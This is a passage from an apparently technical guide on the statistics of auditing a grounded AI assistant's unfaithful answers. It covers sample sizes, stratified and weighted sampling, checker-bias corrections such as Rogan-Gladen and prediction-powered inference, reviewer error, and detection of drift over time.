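| 2% | 87% | 149 | 186 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

These numbers hardly depend on how many answers the assistant gives. At an error rate of 2%, a sample of 149 answers is enough whether the assistant gives 10,000 answers a day or a million.

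A fault confined to one topic is much easier to find by sampling that topic. Suppose 20 of the day's questions are about refunds for students, and the assistant gets ten of them wrong. Those ten answers are 0.1% of the total, so the ordinary sample of 100 will probably miss them all. A reviewer who reads five of the 20 refund answers has a 98% chance of seeing at least one error.

### Estimating the error rate

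The error rate in a random sample differs from the true rate by chance. Its standard error, the typical size of that difference, is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. For a margin of m, the operator therefore needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

answers. With p = 2% and m = 1 percentage point, n is 753, or about seven and a half days of the assistant's 1% sample. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, write the same rule as p(1 − p)/τ², where τ is the standard error that the operator will accept. The operator doesn't know p in advance and has to guess. A guess that is too high is safer because, for rates below 50%, it gives a larger sample.

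A margin of one percentage point is still wide when the rate is 2%, since the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers, about 3,000, which is a month of samples.

For rarer faults, a margin of one percentage point is useless, and the operator will want a margin proportional to the rate. Estimating a rate to within half its value takes a sample with about 15 unfaithful answers, because (1.96/0.5)² ≈ 15. That means sampling about 750 answers if the error rate is 2%, and about 15,000 if it is 0.1%.

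### When the sample contains no errors

If the operator checks 100 answers and finds nothing wrong, the best single guess is an error rate of zero, but the true rate may well be higher. The rule of three gives an upper limit: after n answers with no errors, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. It follows from asking which rate would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n

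After 100 clean answers, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. If the checker catches 80% of errors, that limit rises to 3/(0.8 × 100), or 3.75%. At the invented assistant's true error rate of 2%, a day's sample is clean 13% of the time, or about once a week. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 if the sample contains one error and 6.3 if it contains two.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this limit to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and applies it to tests in which people try to make a model produce harmful output. Kaur also compares how well two possible error rates explain a clean sample, which helps when an operator wants to know whether a repair has worked. Suppose the rate was 1% and the repair was supposed to halve it. A clean sample of n answers is then

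((1 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.005))ⁿ

times as probable if the repair did nothing as it is if the repair worked. By Kaur's calculation, this ratio falls to one half after 138 clean answers and to one tenth after 458. At lower rates, a clean sample says much less. If the repair was supposed to halve a rate of 0.1%, the ratio after 520 clean answers is still 0.77, which is hardly evidence at all.

### Many claims from one answer

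These formulas assume that each checked item adds independent evidence. Claims from the same answer often don't, because they share a question, a source and sometimes a mistake. If the retriever returned the wrong page, all eight claims in an answer may be unsupported, and the operator learns little more from checking all eight than from checking one.

The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike the claims in one answer are. It is the share of the total variation that lies between answers rather than within them. At 0, claims from the same answer are no more alike than claims from different answers, and at 1, each answer's claims are either all supported or all unsupported. With m claims from each answer, the design effect is

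design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent claims that would be equally informative. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) takes the formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys and notes that confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect.

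If the operator checks eight claims from each of 100 answers and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1. The 800 claims then give about as much precision as 258 independent ones, and the confidence interval is 76% wider than the simple formula gives. Checking one claim from each of 800 answers would give the full precision of 800 independent claims, but the reviewer would have to read 800 sources instead of 100.

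*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when grounded models mention individual people, measured the design effect of collecting repeated answers to the same prompt. Four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, giving 20 answers per prompt and 2,400 in total. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the design effect was 5.90 and the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

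The correlation between claims may be much lower. In the biographies that Zhao and colleagues studied, it was about 0.1 and only between neighboring facts. That averages about 0.025 over all pairs of claims in an eight-claim answer, which gives a design effect of 1.2. But those biographies were written from memory, so no single bad passage could make all the claims in an answer wrong. An operator has to estimate ρ from the service's own checked answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation directly from the data, for test questions that come in groups about the same passage.

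The operator needs to apply a correction when drawing whole conversations and counting each turn as a separate answer. If the operator instead draws whole answers one at a time at random, no correction is needed, even if hundreds of the day's answers share a faulty document.

### Sampling each group separately

An operator who knows that some answers are riskier than others can divide them into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. The estimate for the whole service weights each group's error rate by the group's share of all answers:

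estimate = sum over groups of (share of all answers × error rate in the group's sample)

The operator still has to decide how many answers to check in each group. Proportional allocation gives a group with 5% of the answers 5% of the checks. Equal allocation gives every group the same number. Variance-based (Neyman) allocation makes the number of checks proportional to the group's share of the answers times √(r(1 − r)), where r is the group's error rate. This gives more checks to large groups and to groups with an error rate near 50%, where an estimate is least certain.

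In the earlier example, the document search works badly for 5% of the assistant's questions. The error rate is 15% for those questions and 1.3% for the rest. With 1,000 checks over ten days, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Checks on poorly searched questions | Checks on the rest | Standard error | Unfaithful answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no groups | about 50 | about 950 | 0.44 points | 20 |
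| Proportional | 50 | 950 | 0.43 points | 20 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 0.49 points | 82 |
| Variance-based | 142 | 858 | 0.40 points | 33 |

Equal allocation finds four times as many unfaithful answers as a plain random sample but gives the worst estimate of the overall rate. It uses half of the checks on 5% of the answers and leaves too few for the group that contains most of the service's answers. An operator looking for examples to fix might still prefer it.

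In October 2026, Choi and colleagues measured the effect of allocation. They had models answer 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and give a confidence level for each answer. They then grouped GPT-5.5's answers by confidence and simulated an audit that revealed the correct answers, or labels, for only some questions, repeating it 5,000 times for each design. The model's true accuracy was 80.54%. With 200 labels, the root-mean-square error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under variance-based allocation.

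By the standard-error formula, 200 answers drawn without groups would have given an error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was worse than ignoring the groups. Most of GPT-5.5's answers fell into a few confidence groups, and equal allocation used many of the labels on the nearly empty ones. The stated confidence was often too high, but this did not bias the estimates, because Choi and colleagues used it only to sort the answers into groups. The size of the gain may be different for a grounded model, whose answers are free text and whose error rate may be 2% instead of 20%.

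In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) used the AttributedQA collection, which is closer to an audit of grounded answers. In it, 19 systems each answered the same 1,000 questions, and people judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer. The researchers sorted each system's answers into ten groups by an automatic checker's score and revealed 250 human labels. For most systems, sampling without the groups gave 1.5 to 3 times the mean squared error of sampling from each group in proportion to its size. This suggests that a checker's score can be a very good way to form groups, even if the checker is often wrong.

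Variance-based allocation was much less reliable. It requires the error rate in each group, which is what the operator is trying to find out. Liu and colleagues estimated the variation from the checker's scores, which lowered the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, by up to 49.5%, and raised it for the other six, by up to 71.7%. In the worst case, the checker scored every answer in its highest-scoring group as almost certainly supported by the evidence, so the method cut that group's labels from 25 to five, although people had accepted only 77% of the group's answers.

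An operator can also estimate the rates from a pilot, a small first sample from each group. Choi and colleagues used ten answers per group, which is too few when errors are rare. In the running example, ten answers to poorly searched questions contain no errors 20% of the time, and the group would look as safe as the rest. Pooling the pilot with the later sample can also bias the estimate, because the number of further answers checked depended on the pilot's results. Choi and colleagues avoid this by treating the pilot answers as known and using the second sample only to estimate the remainder of each group. When Liu and colleagues pooled the two samples, their nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

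The possible savings are modest. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that reviewing two groups at different rates instead of the same rate cuts the number of human reviews by up to 12.9%, and only when the automatic judge is much more informative in one group than in the other. Sampling each group in proportion to its size is the safer choice for estimating a rate, and Liu and colleagues also recommend it as a starting point. The groups shouldn't be too small. With 100 labels on one collection, using ten score groups for each type of task left 30 of the 40 groups with only two labels each. Using five score groups gave a better estimate.

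### Oversampling risky answers

An operator who wants both examples and an estimate can check risky answers more often, then correct for it. Each checked answer gets a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose the operator uses the equal allocation in the table and finds 75 unfaithful answers among the 500 poorly searched questions and seven among the other 500. The raw rate is 82 in 1,000, or 8.2%. But over ten days, the assistant answered 5,000 poorly searched questions and 95,000 others, so each checked answer stands for 10 answers in the first group and 190 in the second:

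(75 × 10 + 7 × 190) / 100,000 = 2.08%

The log has to record each answer's chance of selection, because an operator can't reconstruct the weights later if the rules have changed.

Weighting cannot correct for answers that have no chance of being selected, so an operator who never checks short answers learns nothing about them. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), which audits data labels rather than model answers, avoids this problem by mixing selection rules. It assigns 40% of the selection probability to groups by size alone and the rest by rules that favor groups with higher or more variable estimated error, so any group that still has items can be selected.

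A very small chance of being checked is also a problem. If the operator checks only 0.1% of the supposedly safe answers, each checked answer has a weight of 1,000. Finding one unfaithful answer among them adds 1,000 to the estimated total, and finding none adds nothing, so the estimate is correct on average but varies widely from one audit to the next.

### Checking only answers that look bad

Reviewers often read only the answers that a checker flagged or a user complained about. This is a good way to find faults, but it gives a misleading error rate. If the invented checker runs on all 10,000 answers, the results are:

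| | Answers | Unfaithful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 650 | 160 | 24.6% |
| Not flagged | 9,350 | 40 | 0.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |

A reviewer who checks only flagged answers will report an error rate of 25%, about twelve times the true rate of 2%. Dividing the 160 confirmed errors by all 10,000 answers gives 1.6%, which is too low because it leaves out the 40 errors the checker missed. The operator can estimate the true rate by also sampling unflagged answers and weighting each group by its share of all answers, or by correcting for the checker's known error rates. The unflagged sample has to be large, since a sample of 100 would contain no errors about 65% of the time.

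Complaints are even harder to interpret, because users decide when to complain. Suppose users complain about 10% of unfaithful answers and 1% of faithful ones. The operator then receives 118 complaints a day, of which 20 (17%) concern unfaithful answers, and users don't report the other 180 unfaithful answers. If making the complaint button easier to find doubles both rates, the operator will confirm twice as many errors even though the assistant is no worse. Users are also unlikely to notice a plausible addition, such as the gym's invented payment period of five working days.

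Statisticians call this problem verification bias. Choi and colleagues show that a selected sample establishes little by itself. If reviewers read 100 of a day's 10,000 answers, chosen because they looked bad, and find that two are unfaithful, the day's error rate could be anywhere from 0.02%, if all the unread answers are faithful, to 99.02%, if none are. Reviewers can justify a narrower range only if they select answers at random.

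### Sampling settings in monitoring tools

Monitoring tools usually let the operator set a sampling rate as a percentage. Arize calls 1% to 10% common in production, and Langfuse considers 5% to 10% usually enough to see a trend. Datadog's *Custom LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluators* gives 10% as an example, and AWS's *SamplingConfig* allows anything from 0.01% to 100%. For the invented assistant, a 0.01% rate would mean sampling one answer a day.

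A percentage alone doesn't show whether a sample is large enough to estimate a rate. Fiddler's documentation, which covers a sampling feature still in private preview, also advises checking at least about 1,000 traces (records of single requests) in each period for which the operator reads the results. With an error rate of 2%, 1,000 answers give a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. The invented assistant would need ten days to collect that many by sampling 1% of its answers, or one day by sampling 10%. Fiddler also advises against sampling less than 1%, but this makes less sense for a large service, since 0.5% of a million answers is 5,000. Langfuse's *Evaluate Production Traffic* describes a more useful aid, which shows how many records matched the operator's filters in the past week and what checking them would cost.

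Some tools allow different sampling rates for different groups. Splunk lets operators set rates by a trace's metadata, for example to check every answer for a new customer and a smaller share of the others. Estimating an overall error rate from such a sample requires the weights described above. In Pydantic's *Online Evaluation*, the chance of selection can depend on the input, but the software decides before it generates the answer, so the chance can't depend on the answer's length or a checker's score. One of the documentation's examples selects only inputs of more than 100 characters, so the error rate for shorter inputs stays unknown.

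LangChain applies the sampling rate after any filters, and one of its suggested filters selects answers that users marked as unsatisfactory. With that filter on, a 10% sampling rate selects a random 10% of those answers, so the sample has all the bias described above.

Two checkers are easier to compare if they judge the same answers. *Consistent evaluator sampling* (Wochinger, 2026) announces that Langfuse now gives the same sample to checkers with the same filters and sampling rate. Fiddler does this too, so a second rule at the same rate adds no new answers. Pydantic selects answers independently for each checker by default, so three checkers at 10% each together cover about 27% of answers.

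Limits on spending or speed can make a random sample unrepresentative. When a checker reaches its weekly spending limit, LangChain pauses it until Monday or until someone raises the limit. If the money regularly runs out on Friday, the audit misses weekend questions. Pydantic drops a check when too many are already running (ten by default), and gives no warning unless the operator adds one. This underrepresents busy periods, when the document search may work worst. TruLens has a limit per minute and a daily budget, and records whether it skipped an answer because of random selection or one of the limits. With such records, an operator can count the answers lost to the limits and lower the sampling rate until there are almost none.

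## Correcting an estimate for the checker's mistakes

The hypothetical checker flags 6.5% of a day's answers, although only 2% are unfaithful, and about a quarter of its flags are right. An operator who knows how often the checker flags faithful answers and how often it misses unfaithful ones can estimate the share of unfaithful answers from the share flagged.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Write r for the share of answers that are unfaithful, s for the checker's sensitivity and f for its false-positive rate. The flagged answers are the unfaithful ones that the checker catches plus the faithful ones that it flags by mistake:

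flag rate = s × r + f × (1 − r) = f + (s − f) × r

Solving for r gives

r = (flag rate − f) / (s − f) = (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 0.02

which is the true 2%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that judge other models' answers. It needs a checker that does better than guessing. If s and f are equal, the flag rate is the same whatever the error rate, and the formula divides by zero.

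The trouble is that the operator has to know f very precisely. Here is what the same 6.5% flag rate gives when the operator assumes a slightly wrong false-positive rate:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 4% | 3.3% |
| 5% (correct) | 2.0% |
| 6% | 0.7% |
| 7% | −0.7% |

An operator can easily misjudge the checker's false positive rate by one percentage point. If the checker flags ten of 200 faithful answers on average, it could easily flag eight by chance, and the operator would then put the rate at 4% instead of 5%. When unfaithful answers are rare, mistakes about sensitivity affect the estimate much less. Assuming a sensitivity of 70% instead of 80% changes the estimated share of unfaithful answers only from 2.0% to 2.3%.

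Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audited systems that sometimes recommend items missing from the catalog. For one catalog, it measured the judge's errors on three labeled items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero, which is harmless for a single report but biases an average upward. With a sample of 100 answers a day, the invented assistant's corrected rate falls below zero on about one day in five, even if the operator knows s and f exactly. To get a monthly rate, the operator should therefore pool the month's flags and correct once.

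The error rates and the flags must also refer to the same unit. A sensitivity measured on single claims can't be used to correct a flag rate for whole answers. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of assistants that carry out transactions, the judge's sensitivity of about 20% referred to patterns of faults but its flag rate referred to turns of a conversation, so the corrected figures were only a rough illustration. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, but with a sensitivity that low, this is very weak evidence that the conversations had no faults.

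### Uncertainty about the checker itself

Choi and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate. In the notation used here, with q for the flag rate, it is

variance ≈ [ q(1 − q)/M + r² × s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f)/n₀ ] / (s − f)²

M is the number of answers the checker has judged. People have labeled n₁ unfaithful answers to measure the sensitivity, s, and n₀ faithful ones to measure the false-positive rate, f. More automatic checks shrink only q(1 − q)/M. Reducing the uncertainty about s and f requires people to label more answers. Dividing by (s − f)² then increases every term by a factor of 1.8 for the invented checker and 11 for one whose s and f are only 0.3 apart.

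Suppose people review 500 random answers and find ten unfaithful ones. The 95% margin of error around the corrected 2% depends on M like this:

| Answers judged by the checker | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.3 points |
| 10,000 | ±2.7 points |
| no limit | ±2.6 points |

Nearly all of the last 2.6 points comes from the false-positive rate, because 98% of the answers are faithful. The operator would do better to ignore the checker and count the ten unfaithful answers among the 500, which gives 2% with a margin of ±1.2 points.

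### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, makes better use of the same reviews. It counts each verdict as 1 for unfaithful and 0 for faithful, and combines two averages:

estimate = average checker verdict over all answers + average of (human verdict − checker verdict) over a random subset

Suppose the checker flags 6.5% of the day's answers, and people review a random 200 of the day's answers. The checker flagged 14 of those 200, and the reviewers find four unfaithful. The average difference between human and checker is (4 − 14)/200, or −5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the share of unfaithful answers is 6.5 − 5 = 1.5%.

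The reviewers alone would have said 2%. PPI gives a lower figure because the checker flagged 7% of the subset but only 6.5% of all answers, which suggests that the subset happened to contain slightly more unfaithful answers than usual. That inference is reasonable, but an adjustment of half a point is far too large when three flags in four are false alarms. A refined version, PPI++, therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ:

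estimate = human rate in the subset + λ × (flag rate overall − flag rate in the subset)

Setting λ = 1 gives plain PPI, and setting λ = 0 gives the reviewers' figure alone. The best λ for the invented checker is about 0.24, which gives 2.0 + 0.24 × (6.5 − 7.0) ≈ 1.9%. In practice, the operator estimates λ from the reviewed answers.

For 500 random reviews and 10,000 checker verdicts, the four methods compare as follows:

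| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±2.7 points |
| Plain PPI | ±2.0 points |
| Human reviews alone | ±1.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.1 points |

All of these margins are rough because only about ten of the 500 answers are unfaithful, but the order and the small size of the gain are clear enough.

PPI stays valid even with a bad checker, as long as the reviewed subset is random. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026) tested this in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* on 568 conversations that experts had labeled for whether an assistant's behavior was a security risk. The experts found a risk in about 52.5% of conversations, and the checker found one in 65.5%. Over 1,000 simulated audits with 100 expert labels each, the PPI intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, while intervals from the checker's verdicts alone mostly missed it. The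 checker's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts', so by the standard formula, PPI with 100 expert labels is about as precise as using 140 expert labels alone.

Merad and colleagues explain that in large samples PPI++ is never less precise than the human reviews alone. With few reviews it can be less precise, because the weight is poorly estimated. An operator can also set a separate weight for each group of answers. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) recommends this when the checker is more reliable on some kinds of question than on others.

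### Deciding how many reviews to pay for

An operator combining a checker with human reviewers has to choose the number of reviews in advance. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, a paper from May 2026, treats the audit as a two-stage sample, in which the checker rates all N answers and people then review n of them. The estimate starts by using the checker's rating of each answer to predict the human verdict. For each reviewed answer, it adds the actual verdict minus the predicted one, divided by the answer's chance of being reviewed. The operator sets that chance, so the estimate stays valid even if the predictions are poor.

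The number of reviews depends on R², the share of the variation in human verdicts that the judge predicts. If n* reviews would be enough without a judge, the paper's variance formula can be rearranged to give

n = N × (1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

In the paper's example, n* is 200 and R² is 0.70. With 2,000 judge ratings, the operator needs 2,000 × 0.3 / (10 − 0.7) ≈ 65 reviews. More judge ratings can't reduce that number below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same result as a rule of thumb: an R² of 0.70 reduces the number of human labels needed by about 70%.

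Checkers for rare errors have a much lower R². For yes-or-no verdicts it is

R² = (s − f)² × r(1 − r) / (q(1 − q))

which is 0.18 for the invented checker. Estimating the assistant's error rate to within one percentage point takes 753 reviews without a checker, and with 10,000 verdicts it still takes 625. The detector that caught 78.5% of unfaithful RAGTruth answers, with a false-positive rate of 10%, had an R² of about 0.48 on that collection, where 35% of answers were unfaithful. In a service where 2% are unfaithful, the same detector would have an R² of only 0.09.

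The operator has to estimate R² from a pilot, and a pilot of 500 answers would contain about ten unfaithful ones. If the estimate is too high, the operator will plan too few reviews. The resulting interval would still be valid, but wider than the operator wanted.

### Whether judges save human work in practice

Choi and colleagues tested this on a large scale in October 2026. Eight models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice test, and each model judged the answers of the other seven, which made 56 pairs. For each pair they calculated a label efficiency, which is the number of human labels a direct random audit needs divided by the number needed to reach the same precision by calibrating the judge. A value above 1 means using the judge takes fewer human labels.

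Only six of the 56 pairs had an efficiency above 1. The best was GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, at 1.45. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its judgments of GPT-5.5, but its efficiency was 0.25, so calibrating it would take four times as many labels as auditing GPT-5.5 directly. A judge that accepted every answer would have provided no useful information, yet it would have been right 80.5% of the time, because that is how often GPT-5.5 answered correctly.

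On MMMU-Pro, a test with images, no pair was above 1. GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of the correct answers there but also 40% of the wrong ones. Even the six favorable pairs on MMLU-Pro save money only if a human label costs more than the break-even price, which was $0.09 for the best pair and $21.55 for the worst.

These efficiencies are optimistic in one respect, because they assume that the operator can choose how many correct and how many wrong answers to label, when nobody knows which are which before reviewing them. But they apply to the Rogan-Gladen correction, which needs an accurate judge. The invented checker has an efficiency of 0.22 by the same formula, yet PPI++ still saves about a sixth of the reviews with it. With its sensitivity of 80%, the checker would need a false-positive rate of about 1.1% to reach an efficiency of 1.

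Multiple-choice questions are also a poor stand-in for the questions a grounded assistant answers. The judge has no source to compare the answer with and more or less has to solve the question on its own, which probably makes its task harder. But wrong answers are far more common than in most services, which makes the correction easier.

At least one test was on faithfulness itself. In *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems*, Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues (2025) audited an assistant that an investment fund uses to examine companies it may buy. They loaded 300 documents from one company, asked 121 questions 20 times each, and split the answers into sentences. GPT-4o judged whether each sentence followed from its cited sources, and people judged a sample. Between 12% and 20% of the sentences, depending on the topic, contained something that did not follow.

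| Topic | Judge's verdicts | Human labels | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Human labels' worth with PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 3,985 | 140 | 79% | 67% | 156 |
| IT | 3,799 | 141 | 80% | 73% | 142 |
| Human resources | 2,408 | 139 | 88% | 82% | 162 |

More than 10,000 verdicts from the judge were therefore worth about 40 extra human labels. In a simulation based on the finance figures, the judge had to agree with people on 93% of sentences before 140 human labels were worth as much as 375. Martinon and colleagues say that writing a prompt good enough for this can take longer than another session of labeling. Their judge is now old, and the verdicts of the better checkers of 2026 would probably be worth more labels. The method they used also assumes a simple random sample, which theirs was not, so the last column is approximate.

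### Using a correction on a different model

A checker's error rates depend on the text it checks. HHEM, for example, detected 61% of the unfaithful answers in one relabeled part of RAGTruth and 27% in another. Measuring these rates takes many labels. Reusing them after every model update, or taking them from a published test, avoids that work, but the rates may not hold for the new answers.

Suppose the invented checker has a false-positive rate of 3% on short answers and 11% on long ones. Three-quarters of the assistant's answers are short, so the average is 5%. Then an update makes the assistant wordier, and half of its answers are long. The average false-positive rate is now 7%. The error rate is still 2%, but the checker flags 8.5% of answers, and the old correction turns this into

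(0.0846 − 0.05) / 0.75 ≈ 4.6%

The operator would conclude that the error rate had more than doubled. In general, the bias from reusing old error rates is

[ r × (change in s) + (1 − r) × (change in f) ] / (s − f)

where s and f in the denominator are the old rates. Here that is 0.98 × 0.02 / 0.75, or 2.6 points. The raw flag rate rose by only 2 points, so the correction made the false increase larger.

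Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found this kind of damage in comparisons between successive versions of coding agents. The study compared 20 pairs of versions on 250 programming problems and used software tests to establish which solutions worked. With the judges' raw verdicts, the estimated difference between versions was off by 3.8 percentage points. Correcting the new version's results with the judges' error rates on the old version raised the error to 19.5 points. Some of the increase is noise, since the correction also magnifies chance errors in the measured rates. But the judges also accepted a larger share of failed solutions from more capable agents, presumably because those failures looked more convincing. In a separate test on customer service, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents by penalizing a habit that had no effect on whether the task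 succeeded.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports how much a judge's rates can differ between the models it judges. It measures this with J, which is s − f in the notation used here. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when judging answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 when judging answers by Gemma 3, too low to distinguish from guessing. On mathematics questions the values were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40. In one biology comparison, using a shared correction ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. PPI++ was more reliable in Fiedler's simulations because it uses fresh labels for each model.

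A November 2026 paper proposes conditions under which an operator may carry a correction over. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, sort a system's outputs into kinds, for example by length and type of task, and correct each kind with its own error rates. In the example above, correcting short and long answers separately recovers the true 2%. Three conditions have to hold:

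- For outputs of the same kind that are equally right or wrong, the judge must have the same error rates whichever system produced them.
- The labeled examples must include both good and bad outputs of every kind that the new system produces.
- The judge must do better than guessing on every kind.

If some kinds of output have no labels, Ameur and colleagues report a range instead of a single success rate. In one of their examples, 20% of the outputs were of unlabeled kinds, so the success rate could be anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Extending the correction from short outputs to all outputs gave 43.1%, which is below the range.

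These conditions are hard to meet. With 48 kinds of output, only 21% of the new system's outputs belonged to kinds with enough labels when there were 600 labels, and 80% did when there were 4,800. The conditions would be even harder to meet for a grounded assistant with an error rate of 2%, because unfaithful examples are so scarce. The operator also has to know which features matter, and for grounded models retrieval is an obvious candidate. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) let their judge's errors depend on whether the retriever had found the evidence, whether the model had declined to answer and whether the answer was correct, because their preliminary analyses did not support simpler assumptions.

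Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend a random human audit of the new system whenever there is money for one, with the judge's verdicts as an aid. When they simulated four agents, a single shared correction was off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Estimates that used a random audit had a bias below 0.3 points. The simulations were partly artificial and used no live judges, but auditing is justified without them, because a random sample of the new model's answers is valid however the update affected the checker. Old error rates may still help the operator plan the audit, for instance in guessing R².

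### When the reviewers are wrong too

All of these methods treat the human verdict as the truth, although people miss unsupported claims and sometimes flag supported ones. Choi and colleagues show that human errors distort a rate in the same way as a checker's. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of unfaithful answers and wrongly reject 1% of faithful ones. They will report

0.90 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 2.8%

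instead of 2%, and more reviews will only make the operator surer of the wrong number.

The reviewers' mistakes also distort the checker's measured error rates. About a third of the answers these reviewers call unfaithful are in fact faithful, and the checker rightly passes most of them. If its mistakes are independent of the reviewers', its sensitivity will appear to be 54% instead of 80%. The Rogan-Gladen correction with these figures gives 2.8%, exactly the reviewers' rate. PPI converges on the same rate, because neither method can correct the reviewers' mistakes.

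If the operator knows the reviewers' error rates, the same formula can correct for them: (0.0278 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 2%. To measure those rates, someone has to check a set of answers more carefully, for example with a panel of experts. The correction is as sensitive to errors in the rates as before, since an error of half a percentage point in the reviewers' false-positive rate shifts the result by about the same amount.

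A cheaper remedy is to have three people review each answer and take the majority verdict, as Chen and colleagues did to label their collection. If the three made mistakes independently, the majority would catch 97% of unfaithful answers and wrongly reject only 0.03% of faithful ones, and the reported rate would be very close to 2%. But reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same answers. Chen and colleagues suspect that the long sources in their collection made labeling particularly hard, and all three reviewers may miss a qualifier on page 30.

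Reviewers should also give their verdicts before seeing the checker's. In the audit of recommendation systems, the labeling form displayed the judge's verdict, which the study lists as a source of bias. If reviewers lean toward the checker's verdict, its sensitivity will look too high and its false-positive rate too low, so any correction based on their labels will leave part of the checker's error in place.

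## Detecting a rise in the error rate over time

An assistant can follow its sources for months and then get worse after a change of model, prompt, documents or users. In *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, Yao Xie argues that operators should monitor for this as factories do in quality control. The operator scores each interaction, learns how the scores normally behave, and sets an alarm for when they depart from normal for long enough. After an alarm, the operator can recalibrate the system, send answers to human reviewers or switch off the affected feature. Xie's article includes no experiments and gives no figures for how quickly the alarm would go off.

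### Why testing every day produces false alarms

Suppose the operator checks 100 answers a day without making mistakes and plots the number of unfaithful ones. At an error rate of 2%, the average is two. A count of five or more has only a 5% chance on an ordinary day, so five looks like a sensible alarm level. But the operator repeats the test every day. The chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks is

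1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that a false alarm is practically certain over a year. The operator can expect about 18. The chart does react quickly to a real change. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the chart has a 37% chance of raising an alarm each day, but by then the operator may have learned to ignore it.

Repeating a standard significance test as data arrive makes a false alarm more likely. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, re-ran such a test after every new observation on two collections of rated texts. Among streams in which nothing had changed, the test raised an alarm in 75% from one collection and 67% from the other. Repeated checks also make confidence intervals less reliable. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recomputed an ordinary 95% confidence interval after each of 3,000 tasks. The interval contained the true rate after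 every task in only 53.5% of the audits.

Averaging over a week reduces the noise. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content*, a description of a content-moderation system, gives a formula for the smallest change that a comparison of two separate weeks can detect. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) puts it at

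smallest change ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/7) × σ

where σ is the standard error of one day's estimate. With 100 perfectly checked answers a day, σ is 1.4 points and the smallest change is 2.1 points, or about a doubling. With the invented checker and the Rogan-Gladen correction, σ is 3.3 points, so the error rate would have to rise from 2% to about 7%. Both figures are for one planned comparison. An operator who recomputes the weekly average every morning is testing repeatedly again.

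### Tests that stay valid at every look

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each answer, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The operator can look at any time and stop once the interval is narrow enough. In Ameur and colleagues' simulation, the confidence sequence contained the true rate at every look in 99.5% of the audits. At any given moment, though, its interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval.

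Many of these methods rest on betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the error rate has risen from 2% to 4%. Each unfaithful answer doubles the gambler's money, and each faithful one multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, a loss of about 2%. If the rate is still 2%, the bet is fair:

0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1

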